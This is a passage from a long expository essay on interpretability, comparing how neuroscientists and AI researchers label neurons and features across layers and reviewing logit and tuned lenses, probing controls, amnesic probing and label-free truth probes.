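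Both studies may be right about their own data. Yang and colleagues grouped neurons by the timing of their activity as well as by what they responded to, and a frontal area that controls licking may be more orderly than the rest of frontal cortex. In either case, that area was organized even though it is far from the sensory input.

Even where a group of neurons exists, its label may not hold over time. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026) describes an MIT study in which mice compared two tones. One cluster of prefrontal neurons stored the first tone and, later in the same trial, the planned action. Neurons in parietal cortex seemed to store only the tone. A researcher who had recorded only the first part of the trial could have labelled the prefrontal cluster "memory for tones" and found strong support for that label.

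### Does the code get simpler or more complex?

The 2024 version of Posani and colleagues' paper also reports that dimensionality rises along the hierarchy. They combined four two-way variables into 16 conditions and calculated the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k. It increased from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of 0.75. That fits the weaker clustering, because neurons in k perfect groups behave like k large neurons and can't take up more than k dimensions.

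In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, Brincat, von Nicolai and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in monkeys, with dimensionality falling steadily from sensory to frontal cortex. They recorded from six areas while the animals sorted moving coloured dots by colour or direction. Activity in the visual areas followed the details of the stimulus, while prefrontal activity mostly reflected the category and the current rule. Barrett and Miller (2026) likewise describe the cortex as compressing signals into fewer dimensions. Earl Miller was an author of both the 2013 paper on mixing and the 2018 paper, so the two findings don't simply come from rival laboratories.

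The choice of conditions probably explains much of the disagreement. The monkeys saw many colours and directions, which visual areas distinguish and prefrontal cortex can merge into a few categories. The mice saw only a striped patch that varied in side and contrast, and the other two variables were whisker movement and expectation, so a visual area had little visual detail to represent. An essay in The Transmitter adds that researchers use more than one definition of dimensionality. For example, a curled sheet of paper is itself two-dimensional but occupies three dimensions, and either number can be the right one to report.

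Posani and colleagues also counted how many ways of dividing the conditions into two classes a linear readout could handle, which may matter more for transfer than the first two measures. The count was above 90% of the maximum in every region. So a method that reads the whole population works about as well in cognitive areas as in sensory ones, even though methods that label single neurons don't. But when almost any division can be read out, success with a particular one is weak evidence that the brain uses it.

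### Deep cells that are easy to read

Some of the brain cells whose firing is easiest to interpret are far from the senses. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire when the animal is in a certain part of its surroundings. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. No sense organ detects position, so the brain has to work it out from sights, smells and the animal's own movement.

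Another example is the face cells in parts of monkey IT, which respond much more to faces than to other objects. For a long time researchers could do little more than compare photographs, but Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) described faces with 50 numbers for shape and appearance and generated new faces by varying them. Many cells responded in proportion to a face's position along one direction in this 50-dimensional space, and their responses didn't change when the face moved at right angles to that direction. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen from the responses of about 200 cells. Although these cells are far from the eye, they became much easier to interpret once researchers could vary faces as precisely as bars.

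Concept cells respond to still more abstract features. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobes of people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. In 2005 they reported one neuron that fired for different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston, and another that fired for photographs of Halle Berry and for her written name. This evidence is thinner because researchers can't vary a person's identity in small steps. They could only try more pictures, and in a later session the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who had appeared in the same television series.

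| Cells | What they seem to track | How an experimenter can vary it |
|---|---|---|
| V1 cells | Angle of a bar | Over the full range |
| Place and grid cells | Position | Over the full range, by letting the animal explore |
| Face cells | Shape and appearance of a face | Over a wide range, with generated faces |
| Concept cells | A person or thing | Only by trying examples |
| Mixed prefrontal cells | Combinations of task variables | Only for variables in the task |

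Across these cases, researchers' confidence in a cell's label is more closely tied to how well they can control what the cell codes for than to the cell's distance from the senses. Place and grid cells are the strongest evidence because they lack the short path from the input that V1 cells have. Position still has the other two advantages of edges, because a few numbers can describe every possible position and a camera can measure it independently of the brain.

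Control over the stimulus also affects what studies of groups of neurons can show. The mice in Posani and colleagues' data had their heads fixed in place, so a neuron that tracked position in a room could not have been identified, and might have looked unspecialized. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn of the opposite mistake, that some apparently specialized neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested thoroughly enough. For example, in 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick, and found that cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, including some place and grid cells, fired at particular pitches. The label "place" accurately described what those place cells did in a box, but was too narrow in general.

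Labels for whole areas can be too narrow as well. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, broke down brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. They found 8 to 20 consistent dimensions in each of the areas known for faces, bodies and places. Most dimensions related to the area's usual category, but some didn't, and even the most selective points in the scans responded to several. Each point averages over very many neurons, so the result doesn't show that individual face cells respond to several dimensions.

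Depth still matters indirectly, because deep areas are more likely to represent things that nobody knows how to vary, and to combine them. Position is unusual in being both abstract and easy to control, whereas the falsehood of a statement is as hard to vary as a person's identity.

### What is different in an artificial network

Several of the obstacles to studying the brain come from the difficulty of recording. Electrodes detect active neurons more readily than quiet ones, a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated, and researchers usually don't know how the neurons they record are connected. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, repeat an input and get practically the same activations, test millions of inputs, and read all the weights. An artificial network has no equivalent of Olshausen and Field's missing 60% of neurons, unless researchers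 choose to study only the units they can interpret.

Two neuroscientists tried their field's methods on a microprocessor and found that complete records of a system don't by themselves supply the right description of it. Complete records also don't provide a way to vary an abstract property. But a researcher can also change any unit in an artificial network while it is running, and so can remove the unit's tuning and see whether the answer changes. Rigotti and colleagues could remove a neuron's tuning only from their recordings, after the monkey had already responded.

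## How representations in artificial networks change with depth

A method that works on token vectors at the start of a language model can fail at layer 20 for several reasons. The vector at a position may no longer mainly represent the token there, the layer may use different directions for the same information, or a feature may not be a single direction.

### Does a position still stand for its token?

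People often treat the activation at the word "Canada" as if it were about the word "Canada". Attention makes this doubtful. An attention head updates the vector h at position i roughly like this:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ,

where V is a learned matrix and the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, set how much position i takes from each position j. After one layer, the vector at "Canada" can contain something of "Chicago". After two layers, it can also contain whatever "Chicago" had picked up from other words. The full stop in Marks and Tegmark's experiments is an extreme case, because it means almost nothing by itself but its vector seemed to hold the truth of the whole statement.

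Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how well each input token can be recovered from the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. At each layer, they trained a linear map to reconstruct the input vector at a position from the activation there. They counted a reconstruction as correct if it was closer to the right input vector than to any other in the same text. Even at the last layer, this worked for 93% of tokens, compared with about 2% for guessing.

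But a vector can identify its token and still be mostly about something else. The group therefore also estimated how strongly each input token x affects a deep vector, using the derivative of one with respect to the other. The share of token i in the vector at position j is

‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The position's own token usually still had the largest share, but in the last two layers another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

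Brunner and colleagues also tried each linear map at layers it wasn't trained on. The map from layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while the map from layer 12 recovered more tokens at most earlier layers than at its own. If other methods also transfer better from deep layers to early ones than the reverse, researchers should develop them on deep layers and use the early ones as a check.

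The 93% figure is probably too high for models like GPT, because BERT learns by filling in missing words, which rewards keeping words distinct. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) finds that the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" mix in a model trained to predict the next word but stay separate in a model trained like BERT.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, ran into this problem when they tried to study abstraction with attention maps, for example by looking for heads that link "Labradoodle" to "dog". An attention map links positions, so we can read it as linking words only if each position still represents its word. They found that by the middle layers the vectors were much less similar to the input token vectors, although the paper gives no figure. They concluded that token identity is lost, but lower similarity doesn't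 establish that. BERT's vectors also drift away from their token vectors after layer 4, and a linear map can still recover the tokens.

In their other, more damaging test, they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically sensible. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in some saliency maps. Attention maps also have a problem that depends on text length, not depth. A BERT head adds up vectors that lie in a 64-dimensional space, so in a text of more than about 64 tokens, some of those vectors are combinations of others. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights then give the same output.

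The second half of *LLMs Explain't* is about property inference, which trains a regression to predict the properties people associate with a concept from the concept's vector. On a list of 541 concepts, the regression scored 0.25, close to the 0.27 it reached when it only had to predict the list from itself. It scored 0.10 with shuffled properties and 0.01 with random numbers. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly as good as the real ones. That overstates these figures, but a method that measured only meaning should have scored close to zero on shuffled properties. When they replaced the correct categories (such as "animal" for a dog) with random ones, the score fell only to 0.23. They left all the other properties intact, so a small fall is less surprising than they suggest.

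All the vectors in this part of the study came from layer 0, where each vector still stands for its token. Depth therefore can't explain the inflated scores, which the group attributes mainly to the sparse property lists.

### Image patches that give the opposite answer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds an extra token, the class token, and the final classification step uses that token's vector. To find out what the network represents in each part of the image, many researchers also apply the classification step to the patch vectors. If the image shows an elephant, they expect the patches on the elephant to get the highest scores for "elephant".

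In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this on 51 trained models. For each model, they counted the images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background. The table groups the models by whether this was true of at least two thirds of the images, less than one third, or a share in between.

| Type of model | Object usually higher | No clear pattern | Background usually higher |
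|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The four inverted classifiers still classified images accurately. Two of them belong to the DeiT family. The object's patches won in 92.2% of images for the largest DeiT model, but in only 1.4% for the next smaller one. A researcher who had checked the method on the largest model would have had good reason to trust it on the smaller one.

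The group also proved that an inverted map isn't necessarily a defect. For a very small transformer with a single attention step, they found many sets of weights that classify perfectly and give identical outputs. The object's patches score higher than the background in some of these sets and lower in others. Roughly, a patch can store its evidence with the sign reversed as long as attention reverses it again on the way to the class token. Training rewards only the final answer, so both versions do equally well. In experiments on artificial images, the same network trained on the same data could end up with either version depending on the random seed.

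In one standard classifier, ViT-B/16, the maps were uninformative in the early layers and improved with depth. This makes sense because the method relies on the output's encoding, so it should work best near the output. The pattern is the reverse of the usual worry that methods work less well deeper in a network.

### Reading deep layers in the output vocabulary

The same idea is older in language models. At the end of a model, the network rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the vector h at an earlier layer:

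softmax(W · norm(h)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the last layer the result is exactly the model's own prediction. The lens therefore has a ground truth at the output, much as an edge detector has one at the input, and the difficulty is knowing how many layers back we can trust it.

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, very early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, but by the middle layers the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive". The post notes that the method could have failed, because a network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the output matrix would then decode them into nonsense.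 GPT-2 probably keeps similar directions because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and because training favours small changes.

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in a test on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically favoured certain tokens. In GPT-Neo this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

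Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, but their average contribution may be large. The directions in which activations vary also drift from layer to layer, so the output matrix misreads vectors from far away. The group's tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

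Training adjusts A and b to match the result as closely as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicted much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A correction learned at one layer usually worked almost as well at neighbouring layers, which suggests that the representation mostly changes gradually. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) checks the tuned lens in early layers, where the logit lens is known to fail, and concludes that the tuned lens's results there reflect information in the activations.

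But the tuned lens can learn to do computation that the model itself does in later layers. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A middle layer might represent France before later layers arrive at Paris. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final answer, it may learn to get from France to Paris itself, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the middle layer already represented Paris. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps like France.

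Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to h would affect the final layer and averages this over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens computes softmax(W · norm(Jh)). Because it measures the effect of small changes, it is less likely to include associations that the model computes later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the text.

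The lens gave uninterpretable results in the first third of the model. It produced useful content from about 38% to about 92% of the way through, and after that it mostly gave the next token. Even in this range, the 25 or so directions active at a time accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, so the lens can't show most of what a deep layer holds. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

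The researchers couldn't tell from the lens alone whether the early layers lack such content or the lens can't find it, so they ran an experiment that didn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Blended tokens never occur in real text, so the model's behaviour may be unusual here. But the result is direct evidence that the code changes in kind with depth, at least for these inputs, so a smooth tuning curve near the input may become a step function in deeper layers.

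*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Another researcher reported failing to replicate them on GPT-2, so the lens may not suit every model.

Researchers still use the plain logit lens widely because it needs no training. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) limits it to the last ten layers and doesn't treat it as causal evidence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the lens to models that have been told not to use a certain word. It finds that the word's probability stays near zero until layer 22 of 28, then rises or falls depending on whether the model goes on to obey. The paper takes this as a sign that the instruction has its effect in the last layers. However, the measured probability would also stay near zero if the lens couldn't read the earlier layers.

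A newer approach avoids the vocabulary. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions can express much more than single tokens, but the models are trained for accurate rebuilding, with no check on whether the descriptions are true.

### Is a deep feature one direction?

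A feature often doesn't correspond to a single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which no unit matches either of a network's two inputs, but rotating the axes gives each input its own axis. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin and colleagues tested whether this matters to people.

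They took 80 neurons from 43 layers of the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and broke down the whole layer's activations on those photographs into a few directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two photographs, using examples that illustrated either the neuron or the direction.

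People did better with the directions in all three versions of the experiment, and the advantage grew with depth. The network also relied more on the directions, since removing one usually lowered its score for the right class more than removing a neuron did. Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of photographs is, not whether anyone understands the feature. In deep layers, people can also solve it by noticing that all the examples are, say, fish. When the researchers tried to control for this, performance on the deepest neurons fell sharply, though the overall difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant.

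The study is good evidence against labelling deep neurons one at a time. But each feature spread over many neurons was still a single direction, so the results don't count against the idea that features are directions.

Some features do need more than one. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day k is at

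(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule. A single direction can't do this, because the first and last days of the week would be at opposite ends of a line. Researchers showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved an activation to a different point on the circle, the answer changed accordingly.

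SAEs tend to cover such a circle with several directions, each of which fires for one day or a few neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping directions of this kind. Someone who read the directions' labels one by one would get "Monday" and "Tuesday" right but miss the circle, which the model uses to calculate.

Later work has found more curved features. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several language models represent numbers on a helix, which they use for addition. The same year, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text along a curve. Its features each respond to a certain range of lengths, rather like place cells.

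Curved features also occur in shallower layers. The angle of an edge is circular, and so is the family of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. These are easy to study because we know in advance that angles form a circle and can rotate an image to check. A deep feature might form a circle, a sphere or a shape without a name, and we wouldn't know which stimuli to try.

Features like these may account for some of what SAEs miss. In another 2024 study, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the reconstruction error. That half may include ordinary features that a larger dictionary would pick up. The other half contained fewer such features, and larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same texts as smaller ones. These results suggest that part of the activation isn't a sparse sum of features, but they don't establish what that part is.

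The number of dimensions that activations occupy also changes with depth. Emily Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers it takes to specify a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. In five language models, it rose to a peak in the intermediate layers and then fell. The layers around the peak were also the first whose activations worked well for other language tasks. Anthropic's researchers found a related change in the directions of the Jacobian lens, which lie in a small part of the space in the first third of the model and then spread out, though the activations themselves may behave differently.

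### Abstract properties that are simple directions

Many abstract properties turn out to be simple in the middle layers, which supports the view that the methods carry over. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three versions shared features for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the right language. Overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers and lower at both ends, where the model has to handle particular words. In this respect the middle layers are simpler than the early ones, because one feature replaces several.

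The evidence that models have a preferred language in their middle layers is weaker. Results from the Jacobian lens suggest that Claude represents concepts in English by default. But according to the outside review, English tokens may have longer output vectors, which would rank them higher in any list of top tokens.

Anthropic's researchers also tested individual directions by changing the model's activations along them. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it chose soccer. When they swapped the activation's strengths along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model said it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

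To see how much of a concept these directions capture, the researchers then split the model's typical activation for a concept into a part made from 16 of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. A few directions can therefore control what a model reports even when they account for little of the activation's variance. The result may not extend to what the model doesn't report, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words.

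### Which methods break

| Change in deeper layers | What it breaks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Positions hold much more than their own token | Attention maps read as links between words, and labels based only on the word where a feature fires | Probes and activation patching, which use the whole vector |
| Layers use different directions for the same information | The logit lens, and any probe or steering direction reused at a distant layer | Lenses, probes and SAEs fitted separately at each layer |
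| Features spread over many units | Labels and feature visualizations for single units | Probes and SAEs |
| Features need several dimensions | Steering along one direction, and SAE directions labelled one at a time | Patching, and probes with several outputs |

Depth affects activation patching least because patching copies an activation without having to interpret it. But a researcher who wants to say what the copied activation contains still needs another interpretability method.

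Most current methods are fitted separately at each layer, which solves the problem of directions changing between layers. But the fitted part may do some of the network's computation itself, as the tuned lens does when it skips the intermediate steps and outputs "Paris".

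## Whether a probe finds what the network represents

Researchers fit a probe to one layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed, then measure its accuracy on new examples.

A probe could pick out nouns with 97% accuracy whether or not the layer represents which words are nouns. The layer may represent only which word is present, while the probe has learned from its training labels that "table" and "river" are nouns. Or the probe may rely on something simpler that correlates with being a noun, such as coming after "the".

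### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for how much a probe has learned by itself. They used ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Table" might always count as a past-tense verb, for example. A probe can only do well on this task by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

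selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 20 points higher on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the network layer represents. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the probe's hidden layer did.

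Selectivity also changes which layer looks best. With the linear probe, the results by layer were:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 score 0.6 points higher on accuracy, while probes on layer 2 score 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity because it is easier to read from that layer. They describe layer 2 as more selective for all their probes, but when the task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

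Nearly all of the change in selectivity between the layers comes from the random tags. The control depends on the identity of the word, an early feature that becomes harder to read further from the input. A deeper layer can therefore gain selectivity without representing parts of speech any better.

High selectivity also doesn't rule out the simpler correlate, because a probe that relied on the preceding word would do well on real tags and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

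The control can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that probes the language model with prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity, the gap between those two scores, would rank it worst of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore argues that success on random tags may not come from the probe alone.

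### Untrained networks and the cost of learning

Another baseline is a network with random weights, where nothing the probe finds can come from the network's training. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that a probe for parts of speech scored 93.8% on such a network and 96.9% on their best trained language model. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical labels, the scores were 85.4% and 93.1%.

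The gap between trained and untrained models grew when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the training data. Probes for parts of speech still reached 94.8% accuracy on the trained model, but fell to 79.5% on the untrained one, below the 81.8% from always guessing a word's most common tag. They thought that probes with plenty of data memorize combinations of neighbouring words. In support, they found that untrained networks preserve the identity of neighbouring words better than any of the trained ones.

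The first layer of the untrained network also scored more than three points higher than the second on parts of speech, although neither had learned anything. A difference between two layers can therefore come from the architecture alone.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned the amount of data a probe needs into a score. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain after every block. If the probe gives the right label a probability p, that label costs

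−log₂ p bits,

which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for p = 0.99. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions at first, so the early blocks are expensive.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a large probe with two hidden layers:

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
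| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer. Code length ranked the two tasks correctly every time, but accuracy ranked them wrongly for eight of the ten versions.

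Even for parts of speech, where linguists have labelled the right answers by hand, the best layer depends on how the probe is scored. Layer 1 is best by code length, while layer 2 is best by selectivity for the same probe.

### How much information is there to find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the layer represents it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy. Their argument uses mutual information, I(T; S), which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Let S be a sentence and T the tags of its words. Processing a sentence can't add information about its tags, so the activations of BERT hold no more than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain, someone could in principle work back from the activations to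 the sentence. The activations therefore can't hold less either, and

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

The same reasoning applies to truth. A probe that has learned geography can classify "Chicago is in Canada" as false from the words alone, so in this sense the information is already present at the first layer.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. In experiments on eleven languages, they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five languages, by at most 9%. It yielded more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, by up to 12%.

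The proof is sound, but it concerns the total amount of information. Someone probing layer 15 for truth usually wants to know what the network has worked out by then, not what a powerful probe could work out from the same words. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a representation can make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define that ease properly. Code length is one way to measure it. A linear probe sets a stricter standard because it finds only what can be extracted with a weighted sum.

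### Information the network doesn't use

A network can also hold information that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network was trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help it. Another was trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. In one design, a probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time on the first network and 82.9% on the second. Guessing would give 50%.

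Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors. With random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. But in a test on artificial strings, networks still encoded a letter that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less information about the letter.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from its altered last-layer activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

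| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction, though six is a small number to judge from.

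They also repeated the removal at each layer. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher who looked only at probe accuracy could therefore overlook layer 3. The removal is imperfect because it takes out only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated properties.

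### Another dataset, another direction

A probe's result also depends on the examples its designers chose. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) took an image network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields and explained it twice, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. It labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector when using ADE20k and a horse detector when using Pascal.

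They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each collection and compared the two directions for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probes were fairly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average similarity was less than 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.024.

Two accurate probes can disagree like this and both still be useful, because many directions may separate the same photographs, but at most one of those directions can be *the* direction for rocks. The two collections also differ in content, with dogs in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, so whatever tends to surround a dog will differ too.

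Ramaswamy and colleagues also question the idea that networks recognize simple things first and build complex ones from them. Using another network's features, they found that the concepts in such explanations were usually harder to learn than the scenes. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The explanation for "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers and bathtubs, which were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. Small or badly lit objects in the photographs may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a network recognizes bathrooms by first recognizing the objects in them.

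### What would a control for truth be?

Random tags work as a control for part-of-speech probes because words recur. "Table" appears many times, so a probe can memorize its random tag. Most statements appear only once, so if each statement got a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, and every truth probe would look selective. A control for truth probes has to assign random labels to something that recurs and that the probe might use, such as the city in the statement, the template or the word "not".

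*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to an abstract property. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

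These probes detect more than position, but position was a shortcut the researchers had already thought of. A probe for "intent to deceive" could instead detect, for example, the wording of the instructions, the topic, the style or the character the model is playing. An ideal control would hold all of these fixed and vary only the intent, but nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Looking for truth without labels

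People's labels reflect what people think is true, which may differ from what a model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tries to avoid the labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method adds "Yes" and "No" in turn to each question and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimize

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

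The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second term penalizes the probe for assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

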